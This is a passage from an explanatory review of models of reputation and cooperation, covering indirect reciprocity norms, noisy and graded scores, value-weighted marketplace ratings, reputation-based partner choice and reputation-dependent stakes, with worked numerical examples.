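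That pattern resembles "Staying", a norm that Sasaki, Okada and Nakai propose in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2017). Under Staying, neither helping nor refusing a bad recipient changes the donor's reputation, so the norm meets Kim and Murase's condition. People don't always use strategies as crude as those of Milinski's players. In a laboratory experiment by Gaudeul, more than 75% of the subjects used strategies from a predicted set of equilibria that can exist only if some players attend to the recipient's record.

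A platform that stores every transaction can look up the recipient's reputation at the time of each one, so it can apply standing where people relying on memory could not. Many platforms have this data but still use image scoring. For instance, if a delivery company counts every declined order against its drivers, they will keep accepting orders from customers known for false complaints.

Norms for group interactions need to excuse a player who refuses to cooperate when even one partner has a bad reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for stable norms in a game where three players can contribute to a common pool. In the 128 most robust combinations of norm and strategy, a good player contributes if both partners are good and holds back if exactly one is bad. If refusals were excused only when both partners were bad, a single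 defector could keep benefiting from the contributions of good players. In 12 of the 128 combinations, however, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation if too many players start with one.

### The pair's own history and the neighbours' conduct

A platform's rating combines how a player has treated everyone. *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* instead gives each direction of each link its own score, so that $i$'s score for $j$ depends on how $j$ has treated $i$. The score ranges from 0 to 100. Each round, it keeps 90% of its value, then rises if $j$ cooperated and falls if $j$ defected. Player $i$ judges $j$ by a weighted average of $i$'s own score for $j$ ("direct" reputation) and the scores their common neighbours give $j$ ("indirect" reputation).

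The 500 players in these simulations are on a network with many triangles. In some triangles, the game two players play depends on whether the third player treats them alike. The researchers set the background games in turn to a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game, a stag hunt and a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. They then varied the temptation to defect in the remaining game.

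Direct reputation did best in every mixture. Cooperation stayed high when the temptation was low and fell only mildly when it was high. With indirect reputation alone, cooperation was higher than in an earlier model without reputation, but it declined as more triangles introduced a tempting game, even when the background was a harmony game. An equal blend of the two gave results in between, and in the harsher mixtures it behaved much like indirect reputation alone. The weighting made little difference when the varying game was a stag hunt. The researchers attribute the gap between direct and indirect reputation to second-hand opinions taking longer to reflect a change in behaviour.

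This result is weaker evidence against shared records than it looks. Players in the model use reputation to choose whom to imitate, not whom to help, and they copy the neighbour they rate highest if that neighbour's payoff is good enough. Links never change, so every linked pair meets every round and always has plenty of first-hand experience, whereas two strangers on a marketplace have none. A score that only one player can see is also closer to a private memory than to a reputation.

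The scores depend on conduct and also on how many triangles the link belongs to, which sets the size of each rise or fall. If each triangle is worth one point, the score of a partner who always cooperates levels off at ten times the number of triangles, or 20 on a link with two triangles and 80 on a link with eight. Players will therefore tend to imitate the cooperators with whom they share the most acquaintances.

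The neighbour-based reputation in the 2025 model by Zhang and colleagues is at the opposite extreme. It changes each round by a random amount that averages −0.2 if no neighbour cooperates, 0 if one does, 0.1 if two do and 0.3 if three or more do. On average, a defector with four cooperating neighbours gains reputation as fast as a cooperator in the same place, and a cooperator with four defecting neighbours loses reputation every round.

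*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* shows how judging people by others' conduct weakens the incentive to help. In its model, people judge someone by the act of a randomly chosen member of that person's group, so helping others does little for one's own reputation, and unconditional defectors can invade. In a network, neighbours' conduct carries some information about a player because cooperators cluster, but a defector inside a cluster gains reputation from its cooperative neighbours. Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in one version of their model, where high reputations helped a tiny minority of defectors survive for a long time among cooperators.

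Cooperation increased when players gave reputation more weight in choosing whom to copy. The researchers describe this effect as limited compared with widening the gap between the two games' benefits. Most of the cooperation in the model therefore comes from the changing games and cannot justify recording neighbours' conduct.

Group impressions are not always harmful. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a newcomer who sometimes judges recipients by the population's general standing instead of each recipient's own record, while residents still judge by individual records. This raised the number of stable cooperative combinations of norm and strategy from 25 to as many as 60. However, the additional combinations could already resist unconditional defectors and had been unstable only against other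 cooperative strategies.

### Labels, scores and mistakes

In a real system, players sometimes fail to help when they meant to, observers misread what happened, and someone occasionally enters the wrong result. For simple standing and stern judging with public good-or-bad labels, Kim and Murase give the benefit needed as

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_i)(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of recording the wrong label, $\mu_i$ the chance that intended help does not happen, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that a refusal passes for help. If all three are 5%, the ratio has to exceed 1.23, and at 10% it has to exceed 1.54. A network of players with four neighbours each needs about 4 without reputation under the death–birth rule. The two figures come from different models, and here anyone can meet anyone, but they suggest how much an accurate public label can do.

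The effect of missing information depends on how the system handles it. If nobody sees an act and the old label stays in place, the threshold doesn't change. When only half of all acts are observed, each label lasts twice as long and is worth twice as much, which exactly offsets the lower chance of being seen. If the label is sometimes unavailable and the player appears as "unknown", the benefit has to exceed $c/q$, where $q$ is the chance that the label is available. At $q = 0.5$ the required benefit doubles. Keeping an old rating on display is therefore better than letting it lapse. Full cooperation in this model also requires donors to help unknown players as if they were good, which gives defectors a reason to reset their identities.

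The offset works only if players stay long enough to earn a new label and everyone agrees on the labels. Suppose each observer keeps a private opinion, and Zoe mistakes a refusal by Yan for help. Xavier, who saw correctly, later refuses Yan and thinks this is justified. Zoe thinks Yan is good, so she marks Xavier down and refuses him, and then Xavier's friends mark her down. In this way, a population can split into camps that regard each other as bad, even though everyone follows the same norm.

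Graded scores limit the damage from mistaken judgements. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let each player score every other player from −5 to 5, adding a point for good conduct under the norm and subtracting one for bad conduct. Anyone with a score of 0 or above counts as good. A player with a score of 5 can therefore be misjudged five times and still receive help, whereas a single mistake is enough to lose help when the only labels are good and bad.

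The simulations had 50 players and $b/c = 5$. Observers saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of those they saw. The leading eight strategies competed one at a time against both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. In the long run, three of the eight made up more than 80% of the population and a fourth nearly 70%. Only one had reached such levels with two labels. Cooperation under the best three stayed at around 85% when the error rate rose to 10%.

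The other four norms, including simple standing and stern judging, failed even with graded scores. Under these two norms, refusing a bad recipient improves a player's reputation, even if that player refuses everybody. Defectors can therefore improve their reputations by refusing one another, without helping anyone. Schmid and colleagues conclude that when opinions are private and noisy, a norm must never reward a bad player for refusing another bad player. Simple standing and stern judging are therefore poor choices for a community that relies on private judgement, although they do best with public labels.

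More grades are not always better. A wide scale protects a good reputation against errors, but observers also take longer to give up on a defector, which hurts cooperators. An intermediate number of grades worked best. One norm's share of the population fell from 89% with two grades to 46% with three. Moving the cut-off between good and bad mattered much less, as long as it stayed away from the ends of the scale.

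Publishing a single record for everyone prevents most disagreement about reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* reports that a public body of assessors of suitable size and strictness can support at least as much cooperation as stern judging under any of the norms. A marketplace that shows every buyer the same rating resembles such a body, but it still has to decide which errors to guard against first. In the three-player games of *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, reducing undeserved bad labels moved many norms into the highest range of cooperation, while reducing undeserved good labels only added stable norms with little cooperation. This agrees with the game-transition formula, in which a false accusation does more harm than a missed defection.

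### Whether a large deal counts for more

Every donation in these models costs the same, so the number of donations someone has made also shows how much they have given. Deals in a market differ in value. If a record counts small and large deals alike, a seller can earn trust through small sales and then use it to commit one large fraud, a weakness called value imbalance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *ReputationPro*, mention an Australian on eBay who took more than 10,000 Australian dollars from buyers this way and a Californian who took more than 300,000 US dollars.

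In their worked example, a seller honestly delivers 198 SIM cards at one dollar each and cheats on two phones at about 700 dollars. If every rating counts equally, 99% of the seller's ratings are positive. The table shows the seller just before and just after the first fraud.

| What the record shows | Before the fraud | After one 700-dollar fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive ratings, equal weights | 100% | 99.5% |
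| Share of positive ratings, weighted by value | 100% | 22% |
| Positive minus negative ratings, equal weights | 198 | 197 |
| Positive minus negative ratings, weighted by value | 198 | −502 |

The weighted share is $198/(198 + 700) = 0.22$. The weighted difference follows *Flow-based reputation* (2012), which multiplies each rating of 1, 0 or −1 by the importance of the transaction, adds up the products and rescales the total.

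Weighting ratings by value lowers the seller's score after the fraud, but it does not protect the first victim, who sees a perfect percentage with or without weighting. The total value of past sales would give a warning, because a seller with 198 dollars of honest trade is asking a buyer to risk 700. *ReputationPro* reports trust separately for each product category, price range and period. The buyer would then find no ratings for phones at that price, which is a much more accurate picture of what is known about the seller. An honest seller who moves up to more expensive goods would also have no ratings at the new price.

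How steeply the weights rise matters a great deal. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, let reputation change in proportion to

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda x}},$$

where $x$ is the value of the deal and $\lambda$ is 0.001 in their tables. In their test case a seller made five honest deals worth 700 each and then cheated on one worth 2,000, and the fall in reputation was larger than the rise from an honest deal. They conclude that the method resolves value imbalance. But $\eta$ is 0.67 at 700 and 0.88 at 2,000, so for a seller with a given reputation the fraud costs only about a third more than one honest sale earns. And since $\eta$ starts at 0.5 for a deal worth nothing, a one-dollar sale moves reputation more than half as far as a 2,500-dollar sale. The formula discounts repeated deals with the same buyer, but a patient seller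 can find new buyers for SIM cards.

Simulations support weighting ratings in proportion to value. In *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (2019), ratings weighted by the money involved gave honest traders both "security" and "equity", while ordinary ratings gave them neither. The result holds for the market conditions in the study, and according to the paper, cheats can defeat the system if fraudulent trade approaches the volume of honest trade. Some honest traders were also classed as fraudsters.

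Weighting reputation by the value of each deal puts players who only receive small deals at a disadvantage. An honest seller of SIM cards needs 700 sales to earn the credit that a phone seller gets from one. A new eBay seller limited to listing 500 dollars' worth of goods a month could not match that one phone sale until the second month. If players also need a good record to obtain larger deals, a slow start makes it harder to get the deals that would build their record faster.

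Weighted records are also more vulnerable to a single error. If the buyer of the 700-dollar phone complained by mistake, an honest seller with 198 satisfied customers would drop to 22% as well. Statisticians measure how much information a weighted average holds by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For these 199 deals the answer is 1.6, so the record is about as reliable as two equally weighted ratings. Capping the weight of any one deal would make the record steadier, but it would also reduce the penalty for large frauds.

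A reputation should weight each interaction by what a cheat stands to gain from it, which is not always the interaction's value. If two donation games differ only in their benefit, a defector saves the same cost in either. Good conduct is then equally hard to fake in both, so under equal weights a player gains no advantage by building a good record in the smaller game and cheating in the larger one. That advantage appears when the cost of cooperating grows with the stakes, as it does for a seller who can keep a 700-dollar phone.

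## Letting reputation decide who plays with whom

In the simplest models of partner choice, cooperators help every partner and defectors help none, regardless of the partner's record. Reputation can then sustain cooperation only by changing who plays with whom.

### Dropping the worst partner

Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, simulated players who each play a prisoner's dilemma with all their partners. On its turn, a player either imitates a partner or replaces the partner with the lowest reputation. The new partner is either the one with the highest reputation among the player's partners' partners or a random player from the whole population.

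Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016), in *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, built a model of the same kind on a square lattice. One random player takes a turn in each time step:

1. With probability $w$ the player changes a partner. Otherwise it reconsiders its strategy.
2. To change a partner, it cuts its link to the one with the lowest reputation, meaning the one that has cooperated in the fewest time steps so far.
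3. With probability $p$ it finds the player with the highest reputation within its search range and links to that player. Otherwise it links to a random player in the range. The new partner cannot refuse.
4. To reconsider its strategy, it compares its total payoff with that of a random partner and copies the partner with the probability given by the Fermi rule.

Khoo and colleagues use payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, $1+u$ for exploiting a cooperator and $u$ for mutual defection. This is the donation game with $c$ added to every outcome and the result divided by $b$, so $u = c/b$. The added constant makes no difference while everyone has the same number of partners, but it favours players with more partners once the numbers vary. If $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a cooperator with ten partners, six of whom cooperate, earns $6 \times 3 - 10 = 8$ in the donation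 game, while a defector with three partners, all cooperators, earns 9. With Khoo and colleagues' payoffs, the cooperator earns 6 and the defector 4. So part of the advantage of having many partners arises because a cooperator loses nothing from a link to a defector in their game.

A reputation that only counts cooperative steps can never fall. If a player starts defecting after 500 cooperative steps, when a steady cooperator has a score of 400, the defector will still rank higher for the next 100 steps and can keep attracting new partners. Fu and colleagues also studied reputations that are discounted over time. If every score lost 1% of its value per step from the moment of the switch, the steady cooperator would overtake the defector after about 70 steps instead of 100.

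### Three rounds of switching

Suppose Cora always cooperates and Dirk always defects in the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. They are partners, and each has four partners in total, two cooperators and two defectors. In the first round, Cora drops Dirk and links to a cooperator. In the second, Dirk's one remaining cooperating partner drops him and links to Cora, who has the best reputation among the partners of that cooperator's partners. In the third, Dirk gets a turn, drops a defector and links to Cora, whom he can reach through a partner they share.

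| | Cora's partners | Cora's payoff | Dirk's partners | Dirk's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | $6 - 4 = 2$ | 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | 6 |
| After round 1 | 3 cooperators, 1 defector | $9 - 4 = 5$ | 1 cooperator, 2 defectors | 3 |
| After round 2 | 4 cooperators, 1 defector | $12 - 5 = 7$ | 2 defectors | 0 |
| After round 3 | 4 cooperators, 2 defectors | $12 - 6 = 6$ | 1 cooperator, 1 defector | 3 |

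Neither Cora nor Dirk has changed strategy, but Cora's payoff has gone from a third of Dirk's to twice Dirk's. Under the Fermi rule with $\kappa = 1$, Cora would have copied Dirk with probability 0.98 if they had compared payoffs at the start. After the third round, Dirk would copy Cora with probability 0.95. A cooperator that reconsiders its strategy before replacing its defecting partners will therefore probably become a defector.

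Dirk's move in the third round shows the weakness of the scheme. Defectors can see reputations too, and they most want to partner with the player who has the best one. In the simulations by Khoo and colleagues, defectors who searched the whole population were often more common than those who searched only nearby, because they could find reputable cooperators anywhere.

The comparison also depends on adding up payoffs over all partners. Per partner, Cora earns 1 after the third round and Dirk earns 1.5, so players who compared averages would still imitate Dirk.

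### How fast partners must change

The probability $w$ sets how often players change partners relative to how often they reconsider their strategies. A player replaces $w/(1-w)$ partners on average for each time it reconsiders its strategy, which is 0.25 at $w = 0.2$, 1 at $w = 0.5$ and 4 at $w = 0.8$.

Fu and colleagues found that partners need to change more often when the temptation to defect is larger and when the network is denser. Cora had only two defectors to replace, but a cooperator with twelve partners, half of them defectors, has six, and it may copy any of them that remain. To replace all six itself before it next reconsiders its strategy, it would need $w$ of about 0.86, compared with 0.67 for a player with two defectors.

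That calculation is too pessimistic, since other players are also dropping defectors. With $u = 0.2$, $w = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$, defectors died out in simulations by Khoo and colleagues, although strategy updates outnumbered partner changes four to one. In their main set-up, where each player starts with twelve partners and can never drop the nearest four, a benefit of five times the cost was enough for cooperation to succeed. On a fixed network of that density, the rule $b/c > k$ would require more than twelve times the cost, and weak selection with the Fermi rule would never favour cooperation.

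Switching partners more often can reduce cooperation. In *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, a 2017 simulation study, the rule players used to update their strategies made no difference while partners were fixed, but it mattered once half of all events were partner changes. Under one rule, very frequent switching reduced cooperation, probably because it gave defectors more chances to find new cooperators. A designer therefore can't assume that a switching rate that works in one model will work in another whose players imitate differently.

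These models also assume that players drop partners with bad reputations. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini let agents learn when to leave a partner. The agents learned to drop defectors, and cooperation again required partner changes to be fast enough relative to imitation.

Some of the gain would occur without public records, because players know from their own experience which partners have defected. But they need a record to know how a stranger will behave. If half the population cooperates, a player who picks strangers at random needs two attempts on average to find a cooperator, and if a tenth cooperates, it needs ten. With an accurate record, it needs one in either case. Reputation should therefore matter most when cooperators are rare. Fu and colleagues found much less cooperation when players switched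 partners without using reputation than when they used it.

The evidence from people is less clear. *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (2016) found in web experiments that reputation raised cooperation only when players could choose their partners. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* cites large online experiments in which reputation may not have been necessary for cooperation.

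### Popular cooperators

Partner switching moves links towards players with good reputations, which makes the network very uneven. In Du and Fu (2011), a few successful players become hubs with many partners, while most players have few links, mainly to the hubs. Du and Fu attribute the spread of cooperation to a feedback loop in which cooperators attract partners, earn more and are therefore imitated more often.

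Hubs favour cooperators because a cooperating hub's payoff rises when defecting partners copy it, while a defecting hub's payoff falls when cooperating partners copy it. When $b = 3$, a hub with 20 cooperating partners gets 60 if it defects and 40 if it cooperates. But partners who copy a defecting hub stop providing it with benefits, and if all 20 do so its payoff falls to zero. A cooperating hub gains a benefit of 3 each time a defecting partner starts to copy it.

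Hubs can form only if players can search widely enough for new partners. When Khoo and colleagues limited the search to three steps on the lattice, no player could have more than 24 partners. Dropping partners with bad reputations still helped cooperators for a while, but defectors won in the long run. When players could search the whole population, cooperators became hubs and cooperation lasted.

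This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues (2008), who found more cooperation when players turned to their partners' partners more often than to random players. But their players chose a partner's partner by reputation and a stranger without that information, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of searching nearby from the effect of knowing reputations. A partner's partner can also be anywhere, so their networks don't limit how many partners a hub can have. Their result therefore doesn't show that a platform should keep its users' searches local.

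In the main version of the lattice model, players who search the whole population lose some payoff for each new partner, while players who search nearby do not. Cooperators who searched widely were most common when the chance of finding the best-reputed player was only 0.15. As that chance rose, defectors became rarer and even a nearby search was likely to turn up a cooperator, so the nearby searchers took over. At $p = 0.5$, wide-searching cooperators first drove the defectors to extinction and then lost out to cooperators who searched nearby.

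### Refusing to play

Reputation can also separate cooperators from defectors without a network. Chen, Schick and colleagues (2012), in *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner's Dilemmas*, simulated 500 players who could all meet one another but could decline to play. Each player's reputation lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many partners it has just cooperated with, so a defector's reputation falls to 0. Two players interact only if each finds the other's reputation acceptable, which in effect means their reputations differ by at most a tolerance $h$.

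If the tolerance $h$ is 1, everybody plays with everybody and defectors take over, as in any well-mixed population. If $h$ is close to 0, cooperators refuse to play with most other cooperators because their reputations differ slightly, so they lose the advantage of meeting one another. Cooperation survived the highest costs when $h$ was about 0.10. When the cost was 70% of the benefit, an $h$ of 0.15 gave more cooperation than 0.05 or 0.35.

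At intermediate tolerance, whenever defectors died out, the remaining cooperators had split into at least two clusters, and members of different clusters did not play with each other. Suppose that a cooperator's reputation settles at the share of the population it helps, and that one cluster has 300 members and the other 200. Their reputations are then about 0.60 and 0.40. This gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.15, so the clusters will never merge, even though all their members cooperate. Only 52% of all possible pairs play, so the population misses nearly half of the available gains, a loss that the cooperation rate does not show.

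The split arises because a player's score depends on how many partners they have as well as how they behave. A cooperator with few partners has a lower reputation than an equally cooperative player with many. Scoring the proportion of interactions in which a player cooperated would give both the same reputation, and cooperators would have no reason to refuse one another. Cooperation also fell when each player could interact only with a sample of the population, especially at the tolerances that otherwise worked best.

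### Choosing members of a group

In a public goods game, members' contributions to a common pot are multiplied and shared equally, so nobody can withhold the benefit from a single defector. But a group can decide whom to admit. In *Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* (2009), players on a fixed network use reputation to choose which neighbours join their group, so cooperators receive more invitations.

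Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci (2014), in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, tested how many members a group has to choose by reputation. Fixed members held three quarters of each group's places. To fill each remaining place, the group considered outsiders one at a time in random order and accepted the first with a positive image score. When groups took outsiders at random instead, there was less cooperation than in a population without group structure. With selection by image score, everyone cooperated after about ten generations, even in groups of 20. The share of places filled by selection did not affect this result.

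The dilemma in these simulations was mild, however. The pot's multiplier was 0.85 times the group size, so a player who contributed 1 got 0.85 of it back and would have gained only 0.15 by defecting. In a group of 20, each contribution of 1 created 17 units of benefit, so a cooperator gained 16 from each additional fully cooperative group it joined.

If 150 players form ten groups of 20, with five places in each open to outsiders, there are 50 extra places per round, or one for every three players. If everyone else has a good record, a steady defector gives up invitations worth about $16/3 = 5.3$ per round to save 0.15. With the multiplier fixed at 3, as in many studies of public goods games, an extra place is worth only 2, and the invitations about 0.67 per round. Defecting now saves 0.85, so losing invitations would not be enough to deter a defector. Vilone and colleagues found that cooperation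 falls sharply with group size when the multiplier is fixed at 3, though they tested this without partner selection. Their result for large groups is therefore convincing for goods whose total value grows with the number of users, such as shared software, but much less so for goods that users have to divide up.

### Choosing whom to help

*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* lets players choose whom to help, but their help is still a one-way donation. Gilbert Roberts simulated groups of 100 in which a donor gives up 1 unit of payoff and the recipient gains 2. A player's image score depends only on its last act. Under random pairing, a donor decides whether to help whoever it meets. With partner choice, a donor looks at random members of its group until it finds one with a positive score, and settles for the last one if it finds none. Declining a candidate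 during the search does not change the donor's own score.

| | Random pairing | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with image scoring | 52% | 96% |
| Cooperation with standing | 85% | 96% |
| Average image score of those who received help, under image scoring (−1 to 1) | −0.13 | 0.92 |

Under image scoring, refusing a defector damages the refuser's own reputation, as the previous section described. Partner choice removes this dilemma because a donor can give to someone else. The reputation norm also matters less when donors can choose. Partner choice raised cooperation by 44 percentage points under image scoring but only about 11 under standing, which already excuses donors who refuse defectors. A designer who lets users choose whom to help therefore doesn't need to record why they refused others, as long as declining a candidate isn't itself recorded. A delivery platform that counts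 every declined order doesn't meet this condition.

Repayment by the same partner did not cause the gain, since cooperation was still 96% when each player gave and received only about once in a generation. Populations that started with only defectors became equally cooperative. But partner choice worked less well when there were few partners to choose from. Cooperation was 95% in groups of ten and 71% in groups of four, where defectors repeatedly invaded.

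### Whether partner choice avoids the cost of refusal

As Roberts and colleagues point out, rewarding a helper lowers the rewarder's own payoff under indirect reciprocity but not under partner choice. In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a player who cooperates earns 2 per round when linked to a steady cooperator and loses 1 when linked to a defector, so choosing the cooperator raises the player's payoff by 3 per round. A one-off donor gains nothing directly from giving to a cooperator instead of a defector, so its reason for discriminating has to come from some norm.

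The strongest reply is that refusing to help a defector harms a donor's reputation under image scoring but not under some other forms of indirect reciprocity, such as standing and stern judging. Partner choice still needs less information, since a chooser has to know only what a candidate did and not whether each refusal was justified.

A second difficulty is that players may not bother to choose. When Roberts let choosiness evolve alongside the willingness to give, choosers settled at only about half the population. Defectors occasionally invaded, and average cooperation was 88% instead of 96%. One likely reason is that donors in this model gain nothing directly from choosing well. The incentive should be stronger in the continuing partnerships that Roberts and colleagues have in mind, where a good choice benefits the chooser.

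Choosing partners can also put a player at a disadvantage. In one variant of the 2015 simulations, a donor who rejected a candidate risked finding nobody else, so after two rejections at a 50% risk each, it had only a 25% chance of donating. This risk reduced both cooperation and choosiness, though not by much. In the lattice model, cooperators who gave up some of their payoff to search for partners eliminated the defectors, but then lost to cooperators who did not.

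Freedom to leave can also undo the incentives to cooperate within a partnership. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) points out that partners can discipline each other less effectively if either can find someone else. Take the two donation games from the earlier section, with benefits of 2 and 1.2 and a cost of 1. A player who defects once against a partner using win-stay, lose-shift earns 2.2 over three rounds, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If that player can defect and leave every round, and each new partner begins by cooperating in the better game, it earns 2 per round, or 6 in total. A record that follows the player to its next partner would prevent this, so cooperation may depend more on reputation when players can choose their partners than when partnerships are fixed.

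Neither mechanism explains every case. Partner choice suits repeated interactions in which both sides benefit and many other partners are available. One-off help to strangers depends on indirect reciprocity, because the person helped gives nothing back. Sylwester and Roberts, in *Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity*, treat the two as separate ways of solving the same social dilemmas.

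According to Roberts and colleagues, evidence for partner choice must show that people give more when potential partners can see it, that others choose the more generous as partners, and that generous people end up with higher net payoffs. Giving more when observed is not enough, because indirect reciprocity predicts it too.

### Partners who can give more

In the network models above, every cooperator provides the same benefit, so the partner with the best record is also the most profitable. Roberts and colleagues assume instead that potential partners differ in both how much they can give and how willing they are to give. A chooser then cares about a candidate's future value, and past generosity is only an imperfect guide to that value.

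Suppose Mia cooperates in 95% of her deals and provides a benefit of 3 when she does, while Noah cooperates in only 60% but provides 10. A partner who pays a cost of 1 per deal can expect $0.95 \times 3 - 1 = 1.85$ from Mia and $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$ from Noah. Mia is more reliable, but anyone choosing by payoff will prefer Noah unless he cheats in more than about 71% of his deals. Partner choice therefore gives a player who can provide much more than the alternatives little reason to cooperate reliably. However, a rival who also provides 10 and cooperates in 90% of deals would force Noah to become at least as reliable.

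Designers face this choice when they decide how to display generosity. Imagine that Pia has 10 units and gives 4, while Quinn has 100 and gives 8. Quinn gives more, but Pia gives a much larger share. If both keep their resources and habits, Quinn will be the more valuable partner. If the next game gives each of them 20 units, we can expect Pia to give 8 and Quinn 1.6. A record of amounts is therefore more useful when wealth or skill carries over, and a record of shares is more useful when everybody starts equal. A single score that combines them can mislead in both settings, so it makes sense to publish the two figures separately.

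The prediction that people pick the most generous partner also has mixed support, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that the choice seems to depend on context. Very visible generosity can look calculated, and some people hide their good deeds. Roberts and colleagues also argue that displays of generosity stay honest because players differ in how much they gain from them, not because of the sacrifice alone.

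A costly display can signal intentions as well as abilities. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a player who means to cooperate for five rounds earns 10 from being chosen, while a cheat earns 3 once before being dropped. A display that costs 5 is worthwhile only for the player who intends to stay. If a cheat could earn 30 from a single deal, the display would be worthwhile for both players and would no longer distinguish them.

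Some players are willing to give but unable to, and a reputation based only on past acts makes them look like defectors. Roberts ran a version of the 2015 model in which a random 10% of players in each generation could not give. With random pairing, their presence raised cooperation because it gave the others a continuing reason to discriminate. With partner choice, cooperation fell from 96% to 81%. A drop to about 86% is unavoidable when a tenth of players can't give, but the other five points must come from players who could have given and didn't.

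## Letting reputation decide what an interaction is worth

Partner choice changes who a player deals with, but a player's record can also change what each deal is worth with the same partners, as when a lender offers a reliable borrower a larger loan. Yue and colleagues simulated a population in which reputation sets the stakes. Cooperators often do well in their model, but the payoffs suggest that this is not mainly because players with good records get better deals.

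### How the model sorts pairs into games

Each player sits on a network and either cooperates or defects with all its neighbours. It also has a reputation score, which cannot rise above 2. A round goes as follows:

1. The population's current average reputation serves as the threshold. Players above it have high reputation and players below it have low reputation.
2. Two neighbours with high reputation play the "high-value" game, and two with low reputation play the "low-value" game. A mixed pair plays the high-value game with probability $p$ and the low-value game otherwise.
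3. Each player's reputation changes according to its own move and its neighbours' moves.
4. Players compare their fitness with a neighbour's and copy strategies by the Fermi rule.

Fitness combines a player's payoff $\pi_i$ with its reputation $\rho_i$:

$$f_i = m\,\pi_i + (1-m)\,\rho_i .$$

When $m = 1$ players care only about payoff, and when $m = 0$ they care only about reputation.

The low-value game is a donation game with a fixed benefit $b$ and cost $c$. In the high-value game, reputation takes the place of the fixed benefit. The temptation to defect depends on what a player can earn from a partner who cooperates, which for two players with the same reputation $\rho$ is:

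| Against a cooperating partner | Low-value game | High-value game |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $b - c$ | $\rho - c$ |
| Player defects | $b$ | $\rho/2$ |

With $c = 1$, $b = 1.1$ and a reputation of 1.5 on both sides, each player gets 0.5 from mutual cooperation in the high-value game and 0.1 in the low-value game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0.75 in the high-value game and 1.1 in the low-value game, so defecting gains only 0.25 in the high-value game, compared with 1 in the low-value game.

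### What the simulations found

Yue and colleagues ran the model with 2,500 players on a square lattice and on a small-world network in which players had ten neighbours on average and half of the links were rewired at random. Half of the players started as cooperators. With $b = 1.1$, cooperation fell as $m$ rose and grew as $p$ rose. Cooperation collapsed near $m = 0.4$ on the lattice and near $m = 0.25$ on the small-world network. The lattice also had a wider zone in which cooperators and defectors coexisted.

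These two critical values cannot hold for every $p$, because in another set of lattice runs, with $p = 0.9$, cooperators came to dominate at $b = 1.1$, 1.5 and 2 although $m$ was above 0.4. (The article gives $m$ as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another.) On the small-world network with $p = 0.9$, the average reputation did not drop sharply until $m$ was between 0.7 and 0.8. Players can give more weight to payoff before cooperation fails when mixed pairs play the high-value game more often.

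Yue and colleagues also started the population with reputations spread evenly, concentrated around the middle or split into two groups. This made little difference to the final level of cooperation, which is unsurprising because a score that stays within fixed limits and changes every round soon stops reflecting where it started. Varying the initial share of cooperators would have been a harder test, because a few scattered cooperators may not find one another in time to form clusters.

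Average levels of cooperation near a collapse can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues ran their model with neighbour-based reputation 1,000 times on the same lattice, with benefits of 2.5 in the better game and 1.1 in the worse one. Cooperators took over completely in 938 runs and defectors in the other 62, so no single run had the average cooperation level of about 94%. A map of averages would look the same whether the system had a 6% risk of total failure or a stable population with a few defectors.

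### Why more high-value games help

The payoffs explain the effect of $p$. In the high-value game, a defector's gain depends on its own reputation, so a defector with a reputation of 0 gets nothing from exploiting a cooperator. In the low-value game it gets 1.1. In the simulations, cooperators mostly had high reputations and defectors low ones, so mixed pairs were mostly a cooperator and a defector. A defector with a reputation of 0 can expect $(1-p) \times 1.1$ from each such pair:

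| Probability $p$ | Expected gain per cooperator | Gain from four cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts this defector's income by almost 90%. Games that change in response to a pair's own actions help cooperation for a similar reason.

The high-value game benefits cooperators much less. It gives them a higher payoff than the low-value game only if their reputation is above $b$. With $b = 1.1$, a pair of cooperators with a reputation of 1.5 gains by moving to the high-value game. With $b = 1.5$ the move makes no difference to them, and with $b = 2$ it lowers their payoff from 1 to 0.5. No pair of cooperators can do better in the high-value game when $b = 2$, because even two with the highest possible reputation get 1 each in either game. Cooperators still dominated the lattice at $b = 2$, so higher payoffs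 for players with good reputations cannot have been the cause.

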